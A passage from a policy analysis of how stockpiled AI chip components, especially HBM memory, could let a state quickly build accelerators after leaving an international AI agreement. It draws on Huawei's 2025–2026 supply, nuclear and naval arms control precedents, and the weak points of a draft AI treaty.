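| Logic dies for accelerators | Probably several years if dry | Need a particular memory type, interposer and substrate | Very little | Nothing without memory; about 4 months on top of a memory stock |
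| Finished substrates | 6 to 12 months guaranteed for similar boards; probably longer if dry and flat | Fit one package | None outside the chip they were made for | Little for a state with its own plants and film; possibly many months for an importer |
| Uncured film | Probably months, even in cold storage | Suits many substrates | Processors of all kinds | Little, unless the state has substrate plants but no new film |
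| Switch chips with a private protocol | Probably years, especially in finished switches | Work with one company's processors | Little | About 2 months if the state's own fab would have to make them |
| Ethernet switches | Probably years | Work with many systems | Almost every data centre | Little for a producer; possibly months for an importer |
| Optical transceivers | Probably years | Need the right socket and speed; some need a compatible switch | Data centres and telecoms | Little for a large producer such as China; possibly months for an importer |

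## What happened as the memory stock was used up, 2025 to 2026

At the end of 2024 Chinese companies had a large stock of HBM, almost no domestic production and very little legal access to more. The next two years are the closest thing to a test of how long such a stock lasts. No one has published a count of the remaining stacks, so analysts infer it from Huawei's output, its choice of products and the price of memory.

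### The forecast of September 2025

Patel and colleagues predicted that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. They expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, including 653,000 910Cs, and thought it could have made 1,175,000 with enough memory.

They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. The supply of logic dies would have been enough for more than 5 million. They concluded that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could make fewer than 1 million Ascends of any kind in 2026. Huawei could use slower memory such as LPDDR, the type found in phones, but they considered it unsuitable for the leading language models.

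The domestic figure was generous. At eight stacks each, 300,000 910Cs need 2.4 million stacks, even before packaging losses. At a packaging yield of 80 per cent, 2 million stacks make only 200,000 working chips.

### Could 13 million stacks have run out?

The forecast looks wrong at first because the Ascends contain only 5.8 million stacks, less than half of the 13 million that China reportedly bought. The 653,000 910Cs contain eight stacks each, and the other 152,000 Ascends, presumably 910Bs, contain four each.

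But a packaging yield of 80 per cent raises the 5.8 million stacks to 7.3 million. Huawei also had to share the stock with other chip designers, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of it, or 10.4 million stacks. If the 13 million includes memory that Huawei used during 2024, that year's 507,000 Ascends took at least another 2.5 million. On these assumptions, Huawei had used 9.8 million of its 10.4 million stacks by the end of 2025, and the forecast was about right.

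Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks but subtracts only those used in chips made since late 2024, about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. Those chips used 7.6 million stacks, which leaves 2.8 million for 2026. The main disagreement is therefore about when the 13 million were bought. Epoch AI dates the purchases to the last few months of 2024, but Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies had been buying since early that year. Some of the memory had probably gone into chips before the controls.

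Huawei may also have made far fewer 910Cs than either organisation thinks. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* says Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies only about 300,000 in 2025. Bloomberg's own analysts called the report unconfirmed, in comments carried by Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

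The table compares these accounts. In every row except the first, Huawei has 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks and a packaging yield of 80 per cent.

| Assumption | Stacks used by end of 2025 (millions) | Stacks left (millions) | Working 910Cs the rest could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei has all 13 million, loses none in packaging and used none in 2024 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 900,000 |
| Output from Patel and colleagues, all of 2024 and 2025 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 60,000 |
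| Epoch AI's output, late 2024 and 2025 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 280,000 |
| Epoch AI's method with 300,000 910Cs | 4.5 | 5.9 | 590,000 |

The figure in the last row is very close to the 600,000 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026, so Huawei may simply have planned to use up the stock.

The duration formula gives similar dates. At the 2025 output that Patel and colleagues estimate, Huawei used about 610,000 stacks a month. If it began 2025 with 10.4 million stacks and received no more, the stock lasted 17 months, until about the end of May 2026. If it had already used 2.5 million of them, the rest lasted 13 months. At the lower output that Bloomberg's reporting implies, the stock could have lasted until the end of 2026 or beyond.

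All these dates depend on SemiAnalysis's unconfirmed figure of 13 million stacks. The output estimates provide a rough check on that figure. Huawei needed 7.6 million stacks to make the chips Epoch AI counts, and smuggling probably supplied only a small part of them. Even the lower output estimate requires 4.5 million, so the stock was very large on any of these estimates.

### How Huawei kept its output up

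Huawei's total output did not fall in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, up from 800,000 in 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected to ship 1.5 million. Epoch AI divides its estimate by source of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | The 2024 stock, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
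| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

All of the growth comes from the 950PR, which has slower memory than HBM. It is used to process users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than generating the answers. The number of Ascends with HBM falls slightly, from about 800,000 to 750,000. Patel and colleagues were therefore right that memory would limit Huawei, but they underestimated how many chips it could sell with slower memory.

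Huawei says the 950PR and 950DT use its own memory, which it calls HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0. It has not disclosed who manufactures either type of memory, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Huawei developed both with CXMT.

Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM in the usual sense. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the logic dies, and the chip's low memory bandwidth also suggests a slower type. HiZQ is much faster and probably is HBM, but in late November *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) still described Huawei as shipping HBM from an unnamed source. An own-brand label is therefore poor evidence of domestic production, and Huawei could be using Chinese memory, foreign memory or both.

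Huawei will present a new HBM design at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The design has twice as many data connections per unit area as the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) notes that it is unclear how close it is to commercial production.

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual Connect event in September 2026 that supply could not keep up. Huawei also brought forward the training version of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. Releasing new designs faster does not relieve a memory shortage, and it leaves less time to use old memory stacks in chips that customers still want.

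### Whether CXMT makes HBM in volume

As of late November 2026, almost 23 months after enforcement began, CXMT had made some HBM, but Downing's survey of the industry found no Chinese company producing it in volume.

The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first report of progress on HBM3E, the generation that still brings in most HBM revenue worldwide, and described production in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, published on 1 September, called it "risk production", the industry's term for making chips before the process has passed all its tests. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were trying the memory with their processors and could use it in products in 2027.

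Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gave the most detailed account of CXMT's HBM3E production on 28 October. Two people familiar with the plans said only 20 to 30 per cent of the company's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3, the generation before. CXMT had also sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve the yield.

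These reports cast doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with domestic HBM. Epoch AI puts the time from wafer to finished chip at five months, so limited production that began in November or December would supply accelerators only in 2027. CXMT's earlier trial output may have supplied some in 2026, but Huawei had to share it with T-Head, Cambricon and others. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* shows how large the competing demand could be.

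Memory bandwidth is another obstacle. Epoch AI assumes a version of the 950DT with four memory stacks and a total bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), so each stack must deliver 1 TB/s. The HBM3E standard allows about 1.2 TB/s per stack, but ordinary HBM3 reaches only about 0.8 TB/s, so memory that performs like HBM3 might leave the chip short of its advertised speed.

Without the 240,000, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 1.26 million accelerators, 510,000 of them with HBM. That is over a third fewer HBM accelerators than in 2025, and nearly all of them would depend on foreign memory.

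CXMT's slow progress also suggests that the worked example was too optimistic in assuming a converted memory plant could start production in month 12. CXMT was far better prepared than most states would be. It was already making ordinary DRAM on about 250,000 wafers a month in 2025, began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, and had stockpiled years' worth of manufacturing tools in case the United States blacklisted it. If a state's memory line started in month 24 instead of month 12, a full stock would save it 25.7 months instead of 13.7.

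A state content with HBM2E might convert a plant sooner than CXMT, whose commercial buyers wanted a recent generation of HBM. But American controls kept some of the best equipment from CXMT, and a state that left an AI agreement could face a stricter embargo, so its conversion could take longer than 24 months.

### What the price rises show

In September 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei had raised its indicated price for the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), an increase of 20 to 50 per cent in two months. Since the start of the year, the price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 to over 80,000 yuan, and that of the 910C from about 90,000 to over 110,000. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, which Chinese companies were increasingly buying through unofficial channels at several times the price outside China.

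Memory was scarce everywhere, so these increases do not necessarily mean that the stock was running out. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) reports that memory costs had risen five- to seven-fold since early 2025 as manufacturers moved production towards AI servers.

Depletion alone also explains the price increases poorly. The price of the 910C, which uses the stored HBM2E, rose by about 22 per cent, while that of the 950PR rose by about a third. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR contains no HBM, a shortage of HBM cannot directly explain its increase. The general memory shortage and strong demand for AI chips probably explain much of both increases. Huawei was evidently selling 910Cs in September 2026, so either the stock had lasted longer than forecast, or Huawei had another source of memory, or it still had unsold chips.

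A report in November was more direct evidence of a shortage. Huawei had told some customers that the Ascend 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory, and had asked some to find the memory themselves, according to *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026), a summary of an article in The Information. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

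At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, more than 40% of the price Reuters gave for the whole card. The request to customers suggests that Huawei had no large reserve of HBM3E. It is weak evidence about the original stock, because that was mostly HBM2E, which would not fit the new chip. Huawei could have been short of HBM3E while it still had some HBM2E.

The price would not necessarily deter a state. The 1.14 million stacks in the worked example would cost about $4.6 billion at $4,000 each, much less than a major state spends on defence. Buying them early at $400 each would have cost less than half a billion dollars. A state short of memory would worry more about whether dealers could find a million stacks at any price, and a single broker's quote doesn't show whether they could.

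### Continued smuggling

Foreign HBM kept reaching China after the controls, though estimates of how much are very uncertain. Patel and colleagues believed one large channel had closed by September 2025, after they exposed it, but thought there were probably others.

Epoch AI bases its estimate on the published monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of involvement in smuggling. It counts revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, and assumes that the memory sold for $15 per gigabyte and that 80 per cent of it went to Huawei. On these assumptions, Huawei received enough memory in 2025 for about 150,000 910Cs, equivalent to 1.5 million 16-gigabyte stacks. Epoch AI presents this as a speculative scenario. The extra revenue could have an innocent cause, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed price.

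A 24-gigabyte stack costs $360 at $15 per gigabyte, which fits the broker's recollection of 2025 prices. At $4,000 per stack, the same revenue corresponds to only an eleventh as much memory. If the distributors' own prices rose at a similar rate, the estimate of 80,000 950DTs made with smuggled memory in 2026 is far too high, but if dealers further along the chain took most of the increase, the estimate may be about right.

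The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and others familiar with the supply chain, but said the trade's full extent was unclear. Samsung and SK hynix told it that they comply with export rules, and SK hynix said it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Both statements could be true if the memory passed through other owners first. The technology site TechRadar, which Stan quotes, noted that The Information's report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The report is reasonable evidence that the trade exists, but very weak evidence of its size.

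Even a modest inflow affects how long a stock lasts. At 610,000 stacks a month, 1.5 million smuggled stacks would have kept Huawei's production lines running for another two and a half months.

### A bridge compared with a single training run

Huawei needed its stocks to last until Chinese factories could replace them. The die bank lasted long enough, but the memory stock probably lasted between one and two years, and CXMT was still not ready to replace it near the end of the second year. Huawei used the time to bring out an accelerator that needs no HBM, which added more to its output in 2026 than domestic HBM did.

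That solution would be much less useful to a state that wanted to train a large model. Accelerators used for training need fast memory, and Huawei reserves HBM for the 950DT, which it intends mainly for training models and generating answers. Other members of an agreement should therefore be careful about relying on total chip counts. Huawei's total nearly doubled in 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate, while its supply of HBM accelerators shrank.

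However, a state planning one training run might need no replacement supply. At a packaging yield of 80 per cent, 100,000 working 910Cs require 1 million stacks, about a tenth of Huawei's presumed share of the stock. Huawei made about 54,000 910Cs a month in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, so it could have made 100,000 in under two months. Huawei sold its chips to many customers, but a state could put them all in one cluster.

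It could also have built a much larger cluster. On the higher estimate of the die bank, combining the TSMC dies still unpackaged at the end of 2024 with 7.6 million memory stacks would have made about 760,000 working 910Cs. Packaging lines, power, networking and software would have limited the cluster long before the memory ran out.

The evidence of a shortage also came late. The price rises became public 20 months after the controls took full effect, and the request to customers 22 months after. In the worked example, a state with a full stock has its 100,000th accelerator by month 9.7, plus about two months for assembly and testing. It could then finish a training run of several months before anyone noticed a shortage. It would also have no customers whose complaints about prices could reveal one.

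## Stock limits and preparation for withdrawal in earlier arms agreements

No one outside China had the right to count its stored memory, so estimates of the stock depend on indirect evidence. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors a similar right to count uranium and some of the parts used to enrich it. Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty and North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty show what states have prepared while still bound by an agreement.

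### Iran's uranium and centrifuges

In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means the time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated that Iran's was two to three months before the nuclear deal, and wanted the deal to extend it to at least a year.

Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel typically needs 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the uranium-235 share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Most of the work comes early, so stockpiled uranium at 3.67 per cent has already had about two-thirds of the enrichment a bomb requires.

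*The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that before the deal Iran had about 7.6 tons of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, another 2.4 tons in oxide form, and about 9,900 centrifuges enriching uranium. Under the deal's *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, for 15 years. For ten years it could enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1s, its oldest type of centrifuge.

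A rough calculation separates the effects of the two limits, assuming that a bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and that each IR-1 centrifuge does 0.9 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment.

| Low-enriched hexafluoride | Working centrifuges | Months to enrich one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 tons | 9,900 | 2 |
| 7.6 tons | 5,060 | 4 |
| 300 kg | 9,900 | 5 |
| 300 kg | 5,060 | 10 |

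Either limit alone would have left Iran four or five months from having enough material for a bomb. The estimate in the last row is close to the official figure of one year once it includes the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges.

To stay under the cap, Iran had to keep diluting its excess low-enriched uranium or selling it abroad in return for natural uranium. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated that the permitted centrifuges could make 1,400 to 2,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride a year, enough to reach the cap in about two months.

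Finished reactor fuel did not count towards Iran's 300-kilogram limit on enriched uranium if Iran could not readily turn it back into gas. An AI agreement would need a similar test for memory already packaged with a permitted processor. The American controls of December 2024 did not cover such memory.

### Counting the centrifuges and their parts

The Iran nuclear deal let Iran store most of its surplus centrifuges rather than destroy them. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, Iran stored about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2ms at Natanz, the country's main enrichment site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verified the deal, monitored them continuously. Iran could take out an IR-1 only to replace a failed one, and the IAEA had to confirm the failure first. Iran stored the surplus pipework and electrical equipment in the same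 monitored hall.

The deal also limited manufacturing. Iran could make new IR-1s only if the spare stock fell to 500, and then no faster than its machines were breaking down. From the end of the eighth year it could make up to 200 each of two advanced types annually, but for the first two years of that production it had to leave out the rotors, the spinning parts that separate the uranium isotopes. The machines could not enrich uranium without rotors, so Iran could gain production experience without adding capacity.

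Inspectors tracked the most important centrifuge components individually. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows (a flexible joint between tubes), including those inside finished centrifuges, and report every change, and inspectors could number and count the parts. Iran also had to declare the machines that made these parts and let the IAEA monitor the machines continuously.

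These component measures were to last 20 years, twice as long as the cap on working centrifuges. After the cap expired, other governments would still have known how many centrifuges Iran could assemble. An AI agreement could likewise keep counting memory after relaxing its limits on chips.

### After the United States left

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, which had no notice period, in May 2018. Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded both the 300-kilogram cap and the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit. Later that year it began reinstalling advanced centrifuges that it had put into storage under the deal. In January 2020 it stopped observing the limit on the number of centrifuges, and in April 2021 it started enriching to 60 per cent.

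In February 2023, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018. The IAEA estimated that Iran had roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

The nuclear deal had allowed Iran to research advanced centrifuges and store machines within set limits. Exceeding the caps appeared to breach the deal, but Iran argued that the American withdrawal entitled it to stop complying. Britain, France and Germany disagreed. They started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 and brought back UN sanctions in September 2025.

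The other parties could follow most of this as it happened, but they lost track of the components first. Iran stopped the deal's additional monitoring in February 2021 and removed cameras in June 2022. An older agreement still let inspectors measure uranium at declared plants. However, the IAEA repeatedly reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors and bellows, meaning it could no longer verify how many Iran had made or where they were.

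A gap in inspections would be a bigger problem for an agreement that relies on counting chip parts than for one that limits uranium. An inspector who returns to a uranium plant can measure the material there and compare it with the plant's capacity, but one who returns to a parts factory has to trust the owner's account of what left the building.

### Japan's battleship designs

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound five naval powers, including Japan, Britain and the United States. Its text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 16 inches. It ran until the end of 1936 and would then continue unless a member gave two years' notice, which would end the treaty for everyone.

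Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, almost the last possible day. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1934) expressed regret but did not accuse Japan of wrongdoing. He acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty, and pointed out that the limits would stay in force for two more years. *The Times*, quoted in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, called the decision "universally foreseen".

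Japan used the two years to design ships that the treaty prohibited. Weapons and Warfare (2020), a military history blog that is not always reliable on dates, counts about 24 designs between 1934 and 1937, ranging from 49,000 to 69,000 tons. By late 1935 the navy had settled on nine 18-inch guns. It ordered the first ship, the *Yamato*, in March 1937, laid the keel that November and commissioned it in December 1941.

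If the designers had waited for the treaty to expire and then taken as long, the *Yamato* would have come about two years later, a delay roughly as long as the notice period. Some of the work may have started even earlier, since NavWeaps, a naval reference site, dates discussions of the gun to 1934 and 1935.

None of this design work broke the treaty, which prohibited building or acquiring oversized ships but not designing them. Members had to report each replacement ship's size and the dates they authorised it and laid its keel, but not their designs or their stocks of guns and armour. A further treaty in 1930 banned new battleship keels from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, but that ban also applied to construction.

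The drafters did restrict preparation in one case. Article XIV barred members from preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening the decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. A merchant ship that a navy could arm in wartime is similar to a phone-chip factory that a state could switch to AI chips. The article shows that a treaty can allow a civilian asset while banning specific changes that would speed up its conversion.

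Other governments knew roughly what Japan was planning. In February 1936, *Secret Building*, a London press report on Papers Past, described plans for surprise naval construction as soon as the treaty ended. That year the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported designs of 45,000 to 55,000 tons, according to a NavWeaps essay that draws on the historian John Prados.

The details were much harder to find out. Most foreign attachés later expected ships of about 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns. The *Yamato* displaced about 64,000 tons, and Japan gave its 18-inch gun an official name that implied a 16-inch one. In October 1942, ten months after the ship entered service, US naval intelligence still listed it at 35,000 tons. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, a thesis on American intelligence between the wars, finds that the Americans made similar mistakes about technology across Japan's forces, though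 they judged Japanese industry accurately.

Britain, France and the United States responded slowly. In March 1936 they signed a new treaty with an "escalator" clause, which allowed them to exceed the limits if an outsider's construction threatened a member, according to The New Zealand Herald's *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938). Early in 1937 they were still trying to persuade Japan to accept a 14-inch limit on guns, as a telegram in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* shows. In February 1938 Japan refused to give the three countries any information about its battleships, according to Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament.

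In the US State Department's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*, the three governments agreed to use the clause and raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. They did so three and a half years after Japan's notice and almost eight months after Japan laid the *Yamato*'s keel. They still had time to respond because a battleship took about four years to build. In the worked example above, by contrast, a state with enough stored memory has the parts for 100,000 accelerators within ten months.

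An AI agreement would have the same trouble with design work. A chip design is a set of files, so warehouse inspections would not find it. A state preparing to withdraw could also work out a matching substrate layout and packaging process on paper. A limit on stored parts would still slow it, but the other members should assume that the design is ready when the state gives notice.

### North Korea's sealed fuel rods

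The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bans most of its members from making nuclear weapons. A member can leave with three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. (Finke gives the period as six months, but Article X of the treaty says three.)

North Korea gave notice of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium and asked to inspect two undeclared sites. The UN Security Council urged it to reconsider, and the United States opened talks. North Korea suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it was due to take effect.

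Those talks led to a 1994 agreement under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme. The country had just unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. North Korea sealed the rods in containers and kept them in a pond at the site, under IAEA monitoring. They were supposed to be shipped abroad later, but never were.

In December 2002, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. Less than three weeks after the first seals came off, on 10 January 2003, it announced that it was leaving the NPT at once, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many members have never accepted the withdrawal as valid, as Finke notes, but this made little practical difference. North Korea said later in 2003 that it had extracted the plutonium from the rods, and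 it tested its first bomb in October 2006.

Keeping the rods in monitored storage was legal, and the 1994 agreement required it. North Korea broke its safeguards obligations when it removed the seals and expelled the inspectors, but it already had everything it needed on its own territory. The IAEA monitored the stock for eight years and gave immediate warning when the monitoring stopped, but it had no means of preventing North Korea from taking the rods.

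Iran's uranium was different because most of it left the country. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran eliminated 98 per cent of its stockpile, so it had to make new material when the deal broke down. A sealed warehouse of memory inside a member state would be closer to the North Korean case. The other members would know when the state took the memory out, but the seal would hardly delay the state.

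North Korea also had a less visible route to a bomb, uranium enrichment, which close monitoring of its declared stock had not revealed. The United States accused it in October 2002 of secretly working on enrichment, but outsiders knew little about the scale of the programme until North Korea showed American visitors a centrifuge plant in 2010.

The response in 2003 was weaker than in 1993. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council, which expressed concern but imposed no sanctions until 2006. Multilateral talks began in August 2003 but did not stop the programme. Any agreement with a notice period should at least state that a suspended notice starts again from the beginning. Otherwise a state could suspend its notice with one day left during one crisis, then withdraw with only a day's notice during another.

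### Uranium compared with chip parts

Nuclear inspectors have some advantages that chip inspectors would lack. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Obtaining them is also the hardest step in making a bomb, so a limit on one material restricts every design a state might choose.

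A stock of enriched uranium reduces the centrifuge work needed to make a weapon, so a state with a larger stock needs fewer machines or less time. Almost any reduction in Iran's stock therefore made its breakout slower. Chip parts cannot replace one another in this way, so confiscating some of a state's memory may cause no delay if a shortage of dies already limits its chip production.

The effect of a cap would therefore vary from state to state. Iran's 300 kilograms could supply about a quarter of the material needed for a bomb. A similar cap in the worked example would be a quarter of the required memory, or 286,000 stacks. If the state's memory line started only in month 12, the cap would cut the time saved by stockpiling from 13.7 months to 2.9. But a state whose line was already running would need only 171,000 stored stacks, so the cap would not reduce the time it saved.

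Memory stocks would also be harder to measure than uranium stocks. An inspector can weigh a cylinder of uranium, assay a sample to find its enrichment, and convert the result into a standard amount. A cap on memory in gigabytes would lump together stacks that do not fit the same accelerators. Inspectors would need a separate count for each generation of memory, and would have to know which accelerators the state could make.

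Commercial trade makes small losses matter more. On the assumptions used earlier for 2024, Samsung was selling about 16 million HBM stacks a year. A missing 1 per cent would be enough for 14,000 working accelerators at a packaging yield of 70 per cent. Sales might be much lower under an AI agreement, which would make the accounting easier. Iran had no comparable trade that could have hidden missing material, since Russia supplied the fuel for its only nuclear power plant.

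Uranium also leaves particles that are hard to clean up completely and that inspectors can find with swabs. That is partly why it was tolerable for the Iran deal to allow up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site. Sealed memory stacks leave no such traces, and they are so compact that a state could move a large stock elsewhere on the first day of a dispute.

Over time, a stockpile of chip parts is a little easier for inspectors to detect than one of enriched uranium. Enriched uranium lasts indefinitely for practical purposes, while chip parts can deteriorate or become incompatible with current designs. A state might therefore have to renew its stock, and inspectors could notice each new purchase. They would have fewer such chances if the agreement froze chip designs, because stored parts would stay compatible.

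The closest nuclear equivalents of HBM are centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. They are manufactured parts with few other uses, and inspectors can number and count them individually. Counting HBM stacks would in some ways be easier than measuring uranium, because every measurement of gas or powder has a small error, while stacks can be counted exactly. The Iran deal is a precedent for this kind of accounting, but it applied to one country under heavy pressure, whereas the United States and China would have to accept the accounting for themselves.

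Baker is fairly optimistic that states could, with enough preparation, verify rules on AI, but the proposal he examines relies on mechanisms built into finished AI chips. Loose memory stacks have no such mechanisms. His review also finds that early nuclear inspections, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A state could leave a store of chip parts off its declaration even more easily than a nuclear plant.

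Iran made its own rotors, so when the IAEA's monitoring stopped, no one outside Iran had a record of production. Inspectors could rebuild the count of a state's imported HBM after a similar gap, because the handful of foreign manufacturers that sell it would have sales records. They would have to monitor the factory without interruption if the state made its own memory.

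## Withdrawal notice and control of parts in proposed AI agreements

The most detailed draft AI agreement would require monitoring of memory factories. Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. A state could still store many parts without breaking the agreement.

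### Which parts the draft covers

Under Article VI, monitoring starts when a factory begins to make a chip and continues until the finished accelerator is in a declared cluster. The article lists the fabrication of HBM and logic chips, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. Plants that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest starting with HBM, logic dies and the later stages of production, because so few companies are involved.

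The article is meant to track new accelerators to their destination and does not limit how many loose HBM stacks a member may keep. A state would have to declare any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, equal to 80 of the 16-gigabyte stacks that Chinese companies bought in 2024. A state would therefore have to declare an AI cluster containing 100 such stacks, but not a million stacks in a warehouse, because only AI chips count as a cluster.

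The state might not need permission to import high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Members need authorisation to sell AI chips to one another, but the article does not restrict their trade in other advanced chips, which the draft defines as those made on a 28-nanometre process or better. HBM does no AI computing itself, so a lawyer could argue that it belongs in the unrestricted group. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definitions to annexes, where negotiators could prevent this by listing HBM as a controlled item.

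Factories that change products are another weak point. Monitoring ends when an owner converts a monitored plant to other uses and the inspectors are satisfied. That makes sense if the plant can't easily switch back, but an HBM plant that switches to ordinary DRAM could return to HBM after a withdrawal, and a logic fab that switches to phone chips could return to AI chips. Inspectors should continue some monitoring of both.

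| Part | Where the draft covers it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Article VI lists its fabrication among the activities to monitor | How many loose stacks a member may hold, and who may sell them |
| Logic dies | Article VI lists their fabrication too | Whether an unpackaged die counts as an AI chip |
| Package substrates | Not named; an annex could include them as "key inputs" or "relevant hardware" | Whether anyone counts them |
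| Networking equipment | Part of the definition of AI hardware; owners must register the interconnects of declared clusters | Spare switches and transceivers |
| Packaging and testing machines | Part of the definition of chipmaking equipment; sales need approval from the agreement's Executive Council | Machines that a state already owns |

Under the draft, broken and surplus AI chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and owners may not salvage components without permission. This closes off one source of parts, since a state couldn't legally stockpile memory by stripping old accelerators, even if that were technically possible.

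Article VI also lets the Executive Council cap annual AI chip production, so that no member can stockpile enough chips to shorten its path to superintelligence after withdrawing. This clause comes closest to addressing stockpiles of parts, but it covers only chips, so a state could stay under the cap while buying far more memory than its chip production required.

Other proposals also overlook stored parts. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including this one. Seven have a registry of chip locations and six track chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories and only two cap production. Their comparison has no category for stored parts. They reason that once every new chip enters a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. This reasoning doesn't cover a stock of parts, because a state can acquire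 the parts under the agreement and turn them into chips after leaving it.

### Twelve months' notice or four

A member could leave the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues on the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During its twelve months' notice, it would have to help the other members certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. This means removing its covered clusters and "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) from its territory, or making them permanently inoperable. The proposal gives only one example of such an asset, equipment for making advanced chips.

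A state that obeyed this clause would have little use for stored parts, since it could neither make dies nor package them. But it would also lose the factories that make its phone and server processors. Few governments would give those up to leave legally, so a state with serious plans would probably keep its machines and defy the clause, or leave without giving notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the clause goes beyond the precedents they could find and that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work. They rely on the threat of "protective actions", such as cyberattacks, seizures of chips and military strikes. These would normally follow milder steps such as sanctions, and a state could still face them after leaving.

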